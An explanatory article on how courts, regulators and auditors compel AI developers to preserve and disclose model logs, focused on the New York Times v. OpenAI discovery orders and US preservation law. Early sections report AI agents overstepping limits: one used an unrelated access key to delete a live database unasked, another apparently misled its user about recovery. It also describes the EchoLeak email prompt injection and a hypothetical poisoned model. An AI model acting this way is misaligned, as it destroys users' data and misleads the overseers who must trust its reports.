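# Compelling AI developers to preserve and disclose model logs in disputes and audits

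## What model logs are, who holds them and why outsiders ask for them

A model log is any record that a developer's systems make of what an AI model received, produced or did, along with the attached technical data, such as the time of a request or the version of the model that answered. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep logs to run their products, trace faults and catch misuse. When someone disputes what a model did, the log is usually the best evidence, and the developer usually holds it. Courts, regulators and auditors have different ways to obtain logs, and much of the law is new. The fullest test of that law so far is a set of copyright cases in the federal court in Manhattan, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want to see what ChatGPT has written for its users.

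Researchers use the word "log" about as broadly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any record that comes from using an AI system, including model inputs and outputs, tool responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which describe how it ran, and records about it, such as risk assessments and design documents. A dispute over a particular event depends mostly on records from the system, though an investigator may need the design documents to interpret them.

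### Checking a claim that an agent deleted a database

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, said that an AI agent had deleted the company's data without being told to. An agent is a model that can act through software tools as well as write text. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, Crane was using the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it hit a credential problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database. Rental customers lost reservations, and Crane called a lawyer.

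Crane also asked the agent what had happened, and it replied, "I ran a destructive action without being asked." This reply is weak evidence because the model composed it after the event, in answer to a user who had just lost a database, and Live Science notes that agents can produce text that appeases the user. In July 2025 a coding agent at another company, Replit, deleted a database and then, Fortune (2025) reported, appeared to mislead its user about the chances of recovering the data. In November 2026 a Chicago law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes. It then blamed its "own carelessness", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

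Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion is better evidence. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reprinted the command and confirmed that it had arrived with a valid key, which gave access to everything in the customer's account. But this confirms only half of Crane's claim. Railway's servers treated the command exactly as they would have treated one from an automated script, so their records can show that a deletion took place but not what Crane had asked for. Abdelwahab does write that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but presumably learned this from Crane, since a hosting company does not normally see its customers' prompts. The two also differ on the damage. Crane reported that the backups had gone too, whereas by Railway's account they only looked unavailable on the dashboard, and Railway restored the data.

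A full check of the claim would need roughly these records:

| Record | What it shows | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | Whether anyone asked for a deletion, or for something that implied one | Any test of the words "without being told to" |
| System instructions (standing text placed ahead of the conversation) | Which rules applied to the agent | The difference between a broken rule and a missing one |
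| Outside text the model read | Whether a file or web page contained planted instructions | The chance to rule out an attack |
| Reply | What the agent told the user, and when | Everything except memory and screenshots |
| Reasoning trace (text the model writes before it answers or acts) | The stated plan, for instance a guess that the data belonged to the test copy | The best clue to what kind of error it was |
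| Tool calls and their results | The exact command and the server's response | The link between the agent and the damage |
| Model version | Which model acted | Assurance that a later test examines the same model |
| Settings | How much randomness the model ran with, and which tools it could use | The conditions for a fair rerun |
| Safety-filter decisions | Whether a separate check flagged the command or let it pass | The difference between a fault in the model and a fault in the guard around it |
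| Timestamps | The order of events | A way to line up records from several companies |
| Access records | Whose key authorised the action, and who has opened the log since | The link to a responsible account, and some protection against tampering |

Some of these records are more useful than others. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of agent incidents into faults in how the system was built, conditions around it at the time, and errors in carrying out the task. They consider reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata relevant to all three kinds of cause, but prompts and outside text relevant only to the conditions. Ezell et al. also warn that a reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced the action.

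Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened, but without the log, outsiders cannot tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults may need different fixes.

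### Who holds which part

Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion, and each would normally hold a different part of the record. PocketOS would have the prompts, the project rules it wrote for the agent and whatever appeared on screen. Cursor would have the software around the model, including its system instructions and the tool calls it passed along. Anthropic would have the model's input and output text, along with its exact version and settings. Railway would have the command it received and the key sent with it. Contracts and privacy settings can substantially change who holds what.

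Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) work through an invented case that follows the same pattern in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A financial firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can collect its logs, prompts, customer histories and tool calls, but it cannot inspect the model itself. The model's provider can, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator begins with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm passes on, then learns that the provider has since updated the model and the version that did the harm is no longer available to test. An invented case cannot show how often this happens, but it seems right that the people an incident affects first usually have access to the least of the evidence that would explain it.

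The developer of a consumer chatbot holds an even larger share of the information. OpenAI builds the model behind ChatGPT, writes the system instructions, runs the filters and keeps the logs. Reasoning traces also often stay with the developer. The user has the visible conversation. Ezell and colleagues point out that the user also has a few things the developer may lack, such as browser settings and the permissions the user gave an agent.

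Only the developer can examine conversations across users. Crane's question concerned one event, but the publishers suing OpenAI want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, which no single user's history can show. According to OpenAI's court papers, the publishers estimate that 0.006% of conversations may be relevant, and there are more than 60 billion stored conversation records. If that percentage holds for all the stored records, about 3.6 million conversations from many different users may be relevant.

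All of this assumes that somebody made and kept a record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of a chip's working memory may last no longer than a single request. The full text given to the model usually disappears when the request ends, unless a system logs it. Logs last longer, but only as long as the company's retention rules allow.

### How OpenAI stores its logs

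Much of what is public about OpenAI's storage comes from OpenAI, and the publishers dispute parts of it. In a brief of May 23, 2025, which relies on a written statement by its witness Vincent Monaco, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it could search the last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations. It keeps the rest compressed in a separate location that it says it cannot search. It would first have to decompress them, at a cost redacted in the public copy of the brief, and even then, it said, it had no feasible way to find every conversation that might matter. It had run only simple text queries, a few sentences long, on the most recent 30 days.

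OpenAI's claim that it "cannot search" probably means only that it cannot look for a given text across all users' conversations. It must be able to fetch a known conversation from a known account, because ChatGPT keeps a user's old chats there until the user deletes them. The search limit is the main obstacle for the publishers, but it may hardly matter to someone in Crane's position, who has one incident to investigate.

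OpenAI's deletion rules differ by product, and its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out most of them. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. It also removes temporary chats after 30 days, according to the policy quoted in Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. Each user controls retention on the Team plan, and the customer's administrators control it on the Enterprise and Edu plans. For the API, the programming interface that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and it never logs them for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. Except under zero retention, OpenAI keeps data longer when the law requires it. A business that discovers an API incident ten weeks late will therefore usually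 have only its own copy to rely on. Anthropic's default in 2025 was also 30 days, Ezell and colleagues report, with up to two years for content that broke its usage policies.

The court order *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep output logs (users' prompts and the model's replies) that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI says this obligation ended on September 26, 2025. Its published rules seem to have stayed the same since, though the evidence is second-hand. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention and Conversation Storage Practices*, a policy tracker's summary from mid-2026, gives the same 30-day default for the API, with an exception for safety. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a vendor's guide with a September 2026 update in its title, gives the same period for deleted chats. OpenAI's account of compression and search dates from May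 2025.

According to the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025), the publishers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of consumer output logs since December 27, 2023, the day The New York Times sued; the other publishers sued later. OpenAI had conceded that its default policy did not retain a "fraction" of those chats, but did not say how large a fraction. In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion alleges that OpenAI made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them, and that it misdescribed other stores of logs that were already searchable and from which it had already removed identifying details. Both sides agree that OpenAI compressed a great many conversations. The claims that it did so improperly and that it could have searched more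 than it admitted remain allegations.

### Three routes to the records

An outsider who wants a developer's logs can sue, turn to a regulator or rely on an audit. A lawsuit requires a legal claim and a good deal of money, but a judge can order the developer to hand over the logs. A regulator needs a statute, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents. An audit is an examination by someone outside the team that built the system, and it may depend on a law, a contract or the developer's goodwill. UK and US government institutes worked with OpenAI to test its o1 model before release. The developer decides what the auditor sees unless something compels it to disclose more.

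In US federal court, a plaintiff starts a lawsuit by filing a complaint, which sets out what the defendant allegedly did and which laws it allegedly broke. Later, during discovery, each side can demand relevant information from the other. A plaintiff who wants logs serves the other side with a written demand called a request for production. If that party refuses or offers too little, the plaintiff can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order it to comply. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that the publishers won such a motion in November 2025.

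District Judge Sidney Stein presides over the OpenAI cases. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery disputes in them and wrote the May 2025 orders. A party that objects to a magistrate judge's order can ask the district judge to review it, as OpenAI did with the order to keep its logs.

Lawyers can also question a witness under oath before trial, in a deposition. When the witness is a company, it must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person on the topics the other side has listed. OpenAI chose Monaco. According to the publishers' July 2026 motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Wang ordered a second deposition because Monaco had come unprepared and OpenAI had obstructed the first. The motion also says that Monaco made an admission at the second deposition about OpenAI's ability to search its training data and output logs, but the admission is blacked out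 in the public copy.

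## When a developer must start keeping logs

A court can order a developer to hand over only the logs that still exist, so US law imposes a duty to preserve. Under this duty, a party must stop deleting relevant information once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Judges developed the duty case by case. Before the 2015 amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the federal courts' Rules Committee considered writing a detailed rule on when the duty starts and what it covers, but gave up because no rule specific enough to be useful would fit every kind of case.

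### What triggers the duty

A party must preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. Spatt (2001) stated this test, which judges still quote, in *Fujitsu Limited v. Federal Express Corporation*, writing for the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 1996 Fujitsu shipped silicon wafers to Texas. The buyer rejected them, and when FedEx brought them back to Japan, the container was broken and oily. Fujitsu told FedEx at once, but in July it threw the wafers away on its insurer's instructions, and then it sued. FedEx asked the court to penalize Fujitsu for the lost evidence.

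FedEx won no sanctions over the discarded wafers. The trial judge had found no intentional attempt to destroy evidence, and FedEx had never asked to inspect the wafers or asked Fujitsu to keep them. Someone who suspects that a model caused harm should therefore write to the developer straight away, asking it to keep the relevant logs and specifying the account, the dates and the kinds of log.

The duty to preserve evidence can begin months before anyone files a claim. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination and retaliation and said that her colleagues' emails would prove her case. Six of the bank's backup tapes, and part of a seventh, were missing. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Scheindlin (2003) ruled that the duty began in April 2001, ten months before the lawsuit. The decision came from the same Manhattan court that is hearing the OpenAI cases. By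 April 2001, colleagues were marking emails about Zubulake as legally privileged although no lawyer was on them, and her supervisor admitted that a suit was "in the back of my head". Scheindlin added that one or two employees' worry about a lawsuit would not normally oblige a whole firm to preserve evidence, but at UBS almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake saw one coming.

Kuperman (2010) surveyed the decisions for the rules committee in *Case Law on Elements of a Potential Preservation Rule* and found that courts broadly agreed on the general test but disagreed somewhat on how likely a lawsuit must be. A Colorado court required more than a mere possibility, since litigation is always possible. A California court required a "probable" suit and held that "a general concern over litigation" was not enough. A Maryland court declined to require that a suit be probable. OpenAI and Anthropic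 must expect somebody to sue them over something nearly all the time, but on any of these views that expectation alone does not oblige them to keep every log.

### What the developer must keep, and whose data counts

Scheindlin limited the duty to unique, relevant evidence that might be useful to the other side, rather than "every shred of paper". It covers both what exists when the duty begins and what the company creates afterwards. The duty centres on the "key players", the people likely to have relevant information. This focus works well for staff emails but is harder to apply to model logs, because the key player may be software. For an incident like the PocketOS deletion, the nearest equivalent to a key player is probably the account, the hours around the event and the model version that ran. Such a boundary is hard to draw in the publishers' case, because any ChatGPT user might have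 received a copied article.

Scheindlin also let companies continue recycling backup tapes held only for disaster recovery, unless a tape was known to contain key players' documents that existed nowhere else. OpenAI's compressed archive somewhat resembles such a tape, but it holds most of the company's stored conversations, so the exception for unique documents would probably apply to many of them.

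The federal rules let one side demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control", and the duty to preserve is limited in the same way. Conversations on OpenAI's servers are in OpenAI's possession, whoever typed them. Control can also cover records that someone else holds. Courts in New York generally ask whether a party has the practical ability to obtain a record, while some courts elsewhere require a legal right to it. A business that can download its logs from a model provider may therefore have to do so before they expire.

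Scheindlin applied the duty to preserve evidence to anyone who is a party to a lawsuit or anticipates becoming one. If PocketOS sued only Railway, Anthropic, as the model provider, might have no reason to keep anything until it received a subpoena. The duty also does not generally require a company to start recording, so OpenAI has nothing to preserve for customers with zero data retention.

### How a litigation hold works, and how it fails

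A company carries out the duty through a litigation hold, an internal instruction that suspends routine deletion. UBS's lawyers issued one in August 2001, telling employees to keep documents about Zubulake, but nobody told the technical staff to stop recycling backup tapes until August 2002. The human resources employee responsible for Zubulake worked in Hong Kong, where the bank's policy was to keep tapes for only one month. Two of that employee's tapes, for August and October 2001, disappeared.

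In a later ruling in the case, Scheindlin also found that the bank's lawyers had not told one key employee about the hold and had never asked another for her files, according to New York Legal Ethics' *Duty to Preserve E-Data When Litigation Threatens*. With model logs, software does most of the deleting, so a memo to staff achieves little unless an engineer also turns off the deletion job. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build a switch for this in advance, with separate settings for users, regions and products.

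Federal Rule 37(e), which governs lost electronic information, requires "reasonable steps" to preserve data, not perfection. Under the official committee note, reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 37*, a party may choose a cheaper preservation method if it works about as well as a costlier one. Routine deletion in good faith counts in a company's favour, though the prospect of a lawsuit may require the company to suspend it.

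### Why a 30-day cycle makes the date decisive

Suppose an agent running on a developer's API sends a customer's money to the wrong account on March 2, 2026, and the developer deletes API logs after 30 days. The log of that request will be deleted on April 1. If the customer's lawyer writes to the developer on March 23 and the developer suspends deletion on March 27, it still has its logs from February 25 onward, including this one. If the letter arrives on April 10, the log has been gone for nine days.

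The developer in the second case has probably done nothing wrong, because Rule 37(e) does not cover information lost before the duty to preserve begins. The customer could argue that the duty began earlier, perhaps because a safety filter flagged the transfer the day it happened. To prove that, the customer would need the developer's internal records, and the 30-day cycle may have deleted those too.

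OpenAI schedules an ordinary ChatGPT conversation for permanent erasure only when the user deletes it, so the publishers' dispute with OpenAI was mainly about deleted and temporary chats.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's duty to preserve began no later than the day The New York Times sued in December 2023, but the parties disagreed about what the duty covered. When the publishers raised the deletion of output logs in January 2025, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". But at the hearing on January 22, Wang asked whether OpenAI could segregate or anonymize the chats users wanted deleted, and what the legal obstacle was: "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

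The publishers complained again in February that deletion was continuing, and they renewed their request in May. On May 13, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) issued a preservation order, which is a court order specifying what a party must keep. OpenAI had still not said whether it would set the chats aside voluntarily, and the publishers' latest letter suggested that the volume of these chats was significant. The order required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

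The order applied only from the date it was issued. If OpenAI was following its published schedule, it could still save chats that users had deleted since about April 13. An order in January would have saved roughly 16 more weeks of deleted chats. OpenAI later described the segregated material as data from April to September 2025, which fits this estimate.

OpenAI asked for reconsideration two days later. On May 16, the court denied the request in a second order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) because OpenAI had not identified any fact or law the court had missed, but said OpenAI could ask again. At a hearing on May 27, the court clarified that the preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. On May 29, it told the parties to begin sampling the 30-day tables of consumer chats.

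OpenAI also took its objection to Stein, who rejected it on June 26. The written ruling, as quoted in MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025), only refers to the reasons given aloud in court that day.

### The users who tried to intervene

Two ChatGPT users tried to join the case to oppose the order. Jason Bramble filed on behalf of a company, Spark Innovations, and Wang denied the motion because a corporation must appear through a lawyer. Aidan Hunt filed on June 6 without a lawyer. *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Hunt had learned of the order from an online forum and called it a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Hunt wanted the court to exempt anonymous chats and conversations about medical, financial, legal and personal matters.

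In a third order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) denied Hunt's motion on June 20, finding that Hunt had not set out a legal claim and that users' privacy was a side issue in a copyright case. Wang explained that the preservation order was meant to find out whether the chats OpenAI deleted differed from the ones it kept, and that it did not give the publishers anyone's chats.

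Wang held that Hunt's motion came too late because a letter filed with the court in February had already touched on users' interests. This seems hard on Hunt, since few chatbot users read court filings and no one had told them that OpenAI might have to keep the chats they deleted. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Belanger that AI companies should give users timely notice of such demands. McSherry also expected the police and other litigants to start asking OpenAI for chat histories. OpenAI was then the only party arguing for users' privacy, and it had its own reasons for wanting the order lifted.

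### OpenAI's objections and the court's answers

OpenAI mainly argued that the deleted chats would add nothing, because it had already kept tens of billions of conversations and the publishers had no proof that people who delete chats infringe copyright more than people who don't. Wang responded by describing a hypothetical user who finds a way around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Wang then asked, "isn't that directly the problem?" Stein took much the same view. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using the model to infringe.

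A small bias of this kind could matter. Suppose the publishers' estimate of relevant conversations, 6 in every 100,000, holds for the chats OpenAI kept. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that users delete a tenth of all chats and that relevant material is five times as common among those. The rate across all chats would then be 8.4 in 100,000, 40% higher than the rate among the surviving chats. Nobody could measure the real difference without keeping some deleted chats, so the court had a good reason to save some. It had a weaker reason to save them all, since a random sample could have answered the same question with far less intrusion. Wang did invite narrower proposals on May 16, including "a means to determine" whether the two groups differed.

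OpenAI told the court that compliance posed "many practical and engineering challenges". Wang acknowledged the difficulty but left open whether the demand was proportionate, which depends on weighing the value of the evidence against the burden of keeping or producing it. OpenAI had to comply in the meantime. Under the committee note to Rule 37(e), whether preservation is reasonable depends partly on proportionality, but a party claiming excessive burden may need to give specifics.

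OpenAI also cited its privacy promises to users. Wang recognized that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to them, but did not accept these as a reason to delete logs. Stein was "seemingly unmoved" by OpenAI's appeal to long-standing privacy norms, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025).

The court's least satisfying answer was on privacy law. Wang had asked in January what law prevented OpenAI from keeping the chats, and on May 16 treated the question as resolved because OpenAI was now taking steps to comply. But obeying a court order under protest does not show that every other law allows a company to do so. This may matter little in the United States, where state privacy statutes such as California's generally let a company keep data that a court requires it to keep, but the question is harder in Europe.

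### European deletion rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their data erased. A company may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, or if the law of the EU or a member state requires it to keep the data. An American court order is not enough by itself. OpenAI could perhaps have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would then have had to argue that it needed Europeans' deleted chats for the lawsuit while telling the court in New York that they were irrelevant.

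In a 1987 case against two French aircraft makers, the Supreme Court held that US courts can order disclosure even when foreign law forbids it, though judges should consider the foreign country's interests. The case was about handing over documents, but the same reasoning presumably applies to keeping them, so a developer can face two incompatible legal commands. Neither of Wang's May orders analyzes a European provision. On the GDPR, OpenAI said publicly only that it was complying "because we must follow the law" and that the demand did not match its privacy standards.

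The parties eventually settled most of this by agreement. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's obligation to preserve newly deleted chats. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already segregated, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. This exception depends on where the request was made, not on the user's nationality, so it doesn't cover a German writing from New York.

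This exception does not cover accounts connected with almost 90 listed web domains. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving those accounts' output logs, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains look like news sites, so the publishers probably wanted to know whether anyone was using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles. Preserving the logs of any of these accounts used in Europe still conflicts with deletion rights.

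The stipulation also left the parties' duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged, so the end of the order did not give OpenAI general permission to delete relevant evidence. The publishers have since alleged that OpenAI failed to preserve evidence it should have kept.

### Behaviour that nobody has noticed

A duty to keep logs that begins only when a dispute is foreseeable protects evidence poorly if nobody has noticed the behaviour in question. For example, a model might give one group of customers subtly worse financial advice for a year. Customers don't see each other's answers, so nobody complains, and the developer has no reason to expect a particular lawsuit. If it deletes API logs after 30 days, eleven months of them will be gone by the time a researcher spots the pattern. Many consumer chats would survive, but only because of a product decision that OpenAI could change.

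If a developer's staff investigate an incident and conclude that a customer will probably sue, the duty can begin before the customer knows about the incident, much as it did at UBS. This rewards developers that don't investigate. The "should have known" part of the test limits that advantage, but it is hard to show what a company should have foreseen about behaviour it never examined. The committee note also warns judges against using hindsight to decide what a party should have kept.

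Starting the duty earlier for everyone would be expensive. The Rules Committee heard from organizations that had spent millions of dollars preserving data for lawsuits that might never come. It still rejected calls to start the duty only when a lawsuit is filed, because too much evidence would disappear before then. Long retention also threatens privacy. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than necessary. That principle is reasonable but difficult to apply here, since nobody knows in advance how long it will take to discover a fault.

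A statute can avoid the problem of notice by requiring certain systems to keep logs from the first day for a fixed period. But this would not automatically help someone suing in the United States, because under the committee note, a company that breaks a separate retention law has not necessarily breached its duty to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit.

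## How a court decides which logs must be handed over

A developer that keeps a log does not automatically have to disclose it. Wang's order that OpenAI keep deleted chats did not give the publishers a right to read them. To read any ChatGPT conversations, they had to meet a separate test in Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), which lets a party obtain unprivileged material if it is relevant to either side's "claim or defense" and producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case.

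### Relevance and proportionality

Relevance depends on each side's claims and defenses. A log is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely, even if a judge would not admit it at trial. If a developer defends itself by describing how people generally use its model, those people's conversations become relevant. Privileged material, such as confidential exchanges with lawyers, is exempt.

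The rule lists six factors for proportionality. On the second of them, the money at stake, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works that the publishers are asserting at 10.8 million. The factors apply to the ChatGPT logs roughly as follows:

| Factor | How it applies to the ChatGPT logs |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | The case may help settle whether developers can train on published work without permission |
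| Amount in controversy | Very large, given the number of works |
| Each side's access to the information | OpenAI has the logs, and the publishers have only what they can get ChatGPT to write for them |
| Each side's resources | OpenAI can afford an expensive production |
| Importance of the discovery to the issues | Little else shows what ChatGPT wrote for ordinary users |
| Whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit | Engineering work and users' privacy count against production |

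The party that wants the material must show both relevance and proportionality, as Wang (2025) told OpenAI and Microsoft on September 19, 2025, in *Opinion & Order Re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*. The two companies wanted the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal tool through which the Times's staff use OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) counted 82,150 of these logs. According to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025), reviewing and producing them would have taken three months and cost nearly $1 million, which works out to about $12 a log.

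Wang refused OpenAI's request for the logs, which showed how the Times's staff used OpenAI's models. OpenAI hoped to show that its models help journalists, which it thought would support its defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. But fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles, not on how the staff used the models, and the Times cannot infringe its own copyright.

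### How a request becomes a motion to compel

Rule 34 requires a party requesting documents or data to describe them with reasonable particularity. The other side normally has 30 days to respond and must give specific reasons for any refusal. If the lawyers confer and still disagree, the requesting party can file a motion to compel under Rule 37. That motion concerns what the party requested, so the wording of a request can still be important over a year later.

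In May 2024 the publishers asked OpenAI for chat logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its stored conversations, and the two sides began negotiating over a sample. According to a later court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June, and the publishers moved to compel 120 million in July. The publishers then accepted 20 million but said they would keep asking for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out OpenAI's business, education and API customers.

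This settled the sample's size but not who would search it. OpenAI spent about two and a half months retrieving the chats and de-identifying them (removing or masking details that could identify users). In October the publishers asked for all 20 million chats. OpenAI said it would hand over only those related to their works. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on a deal, and OpenAI denied that there had been one.

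On October 30 OpenAI proposed searching the sample for agreed keywords and for strings of words that matched the publishers' works, then producing the hits. For all the other chats it would use classifiers, programs that label a conversation by type, so that the publishers could learn how people use ChatGPT without reading what they wrote. Similar methods had already come up in the case. In May, Wang had told the parties to use classifiers for API logs, and an earlier sampling protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* gave the publishers only a count of hits for each search term.

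### The order to produce the whole sample

Wang granted the publishers' motion on November 7, 2025. The two-page *Order* does not decide whether OpenAI had broken a deal. Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than de-identification and the existing protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Wang also cited a California case in which Anthropic had to produce 5 million records.

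OpenAI complained that the order did not discuss relevance or proportionality, and that it went far beyond chats "related to" the publishers' content. The first complaint seems fair. Wang declined to reconsider but gave fuller reasons on December 3. Wang found that chats reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defences. Wang called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought the burden on users and OpenAI was minimal. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order.

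OpenAI had weakened its argument about burden by de-identifying the whole sample before the parties agreed on what it would produce. Wang asked why OpenAI had done so if it never meant to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies chats before analyzing their content. On December 4, Wang told OpenAI to give the same chats to the book authors who are also suing it.

### Why ordinary chats were relevant

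OpenAI's main objection was that nearly all of the chats were irrelevant to the case. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. News Plaintiffs (2025) denied conceding that the rest were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI's research, which they read as showing that 14–24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of content the publishers produce. OpenAI replied that asking ChatGPT how to poach an egg does not make a chat relevant, although recipes were among the topics the publishers had listed.

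Courts judge fair use partly by whether the copying harms the market for the original. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT does not replace a newspaper, the publishers need to see ordinary chats to test that. OpenAI and Microsoft also argue that their models have substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. Wang had written in September that this defence requires looking at both infringing and non-infringing uses, and that the defendants admitted they already had highly relevant evidence of how people use the models. It would be unfair to let them rely on that evidence if the publishers could not examine it.

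OpenAI's better argument was that classifiers could show how people use ChatGPT without exposing anyone's words. This might have been enough for a simple question, such as what share of chats concern the news. But someone has to decide what counts as news, and the publishers could check the labels only by reading some of the chats, including some labelled irrelevant. Searches for matching text have a similar weakness, because they can miss a close paraphrase that saves a reader from buying the article. A compromise might have given the publishers the search hits plus a much smaller random sample of chats for checking the labels.

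### Gmail, Noom and the wiretapped calls

In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI argued that courts do not let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". This is a good comparison for users' messages to ChatGPT, which can be as private as any email. It is weaker for ChatGPT's replies, because OpenAI's own model wrote the ones that the publishers say copy their work, while Google does not write its users' emails.

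OpenAI also relied on two earlier cases. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), according to OpenAI (2025), the plaintiffs wanted unfiltered chat logs from a weight-loss app's automated coach. The judge, who sits in the same Manhattan court, ordered keyword searches instead, to avoid exposing "highly personal, irrelevant information". Wang replied that the ChatGPT logs, unlike the Noom chats, were all relevant.

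The other case, *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), came from the appeals court above Stein and Wang. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was suing the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam for insider trading, wanted recordings of thousands of phone calls that criminal investigators had wiretapped. The trial judge ordered disclosure of them all, but the appeals court overturned the order because it was not limited to relevant calls. The appeals court added that a protective order was not enough because the SEC would still hear the irrelevant calls.

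Stein rejected the comparison on January 5, 2026. He reasoned that the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, while ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (quoted in National Law Review) and OpenAI's right to keep the logs was not in question. This only partly answers the comparison, because the appeals court had said that the SEC had no right to irrelevant calls "even if lawfully intercepted", and someone who tells ChatGPT about an illness has not chosen to tell The New York Times. The better distinction is that Wang had found all the chats relevant. If that finding is wrong, both *Noom* and *Rajaratnam* support OpenAI.

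OpenAI also accused Wang of a double standard because the Times had kept its own chat logs private. But Wang had refused to order disclosure of those logs because they were irrelevant and producing them would have been disproportionate. People at the Times were also not the users whose behaviour was in dispute.

### What Stein decided

A district judge can set aside a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. District Judge Stein found that Magistrate Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). Wang had never explicitly explained what was wrong with OpenAI's search proposal, but Stein held that this was not an error because Wang had given adequate reasons for ordering the whole sample (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT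 logs*, 2026).

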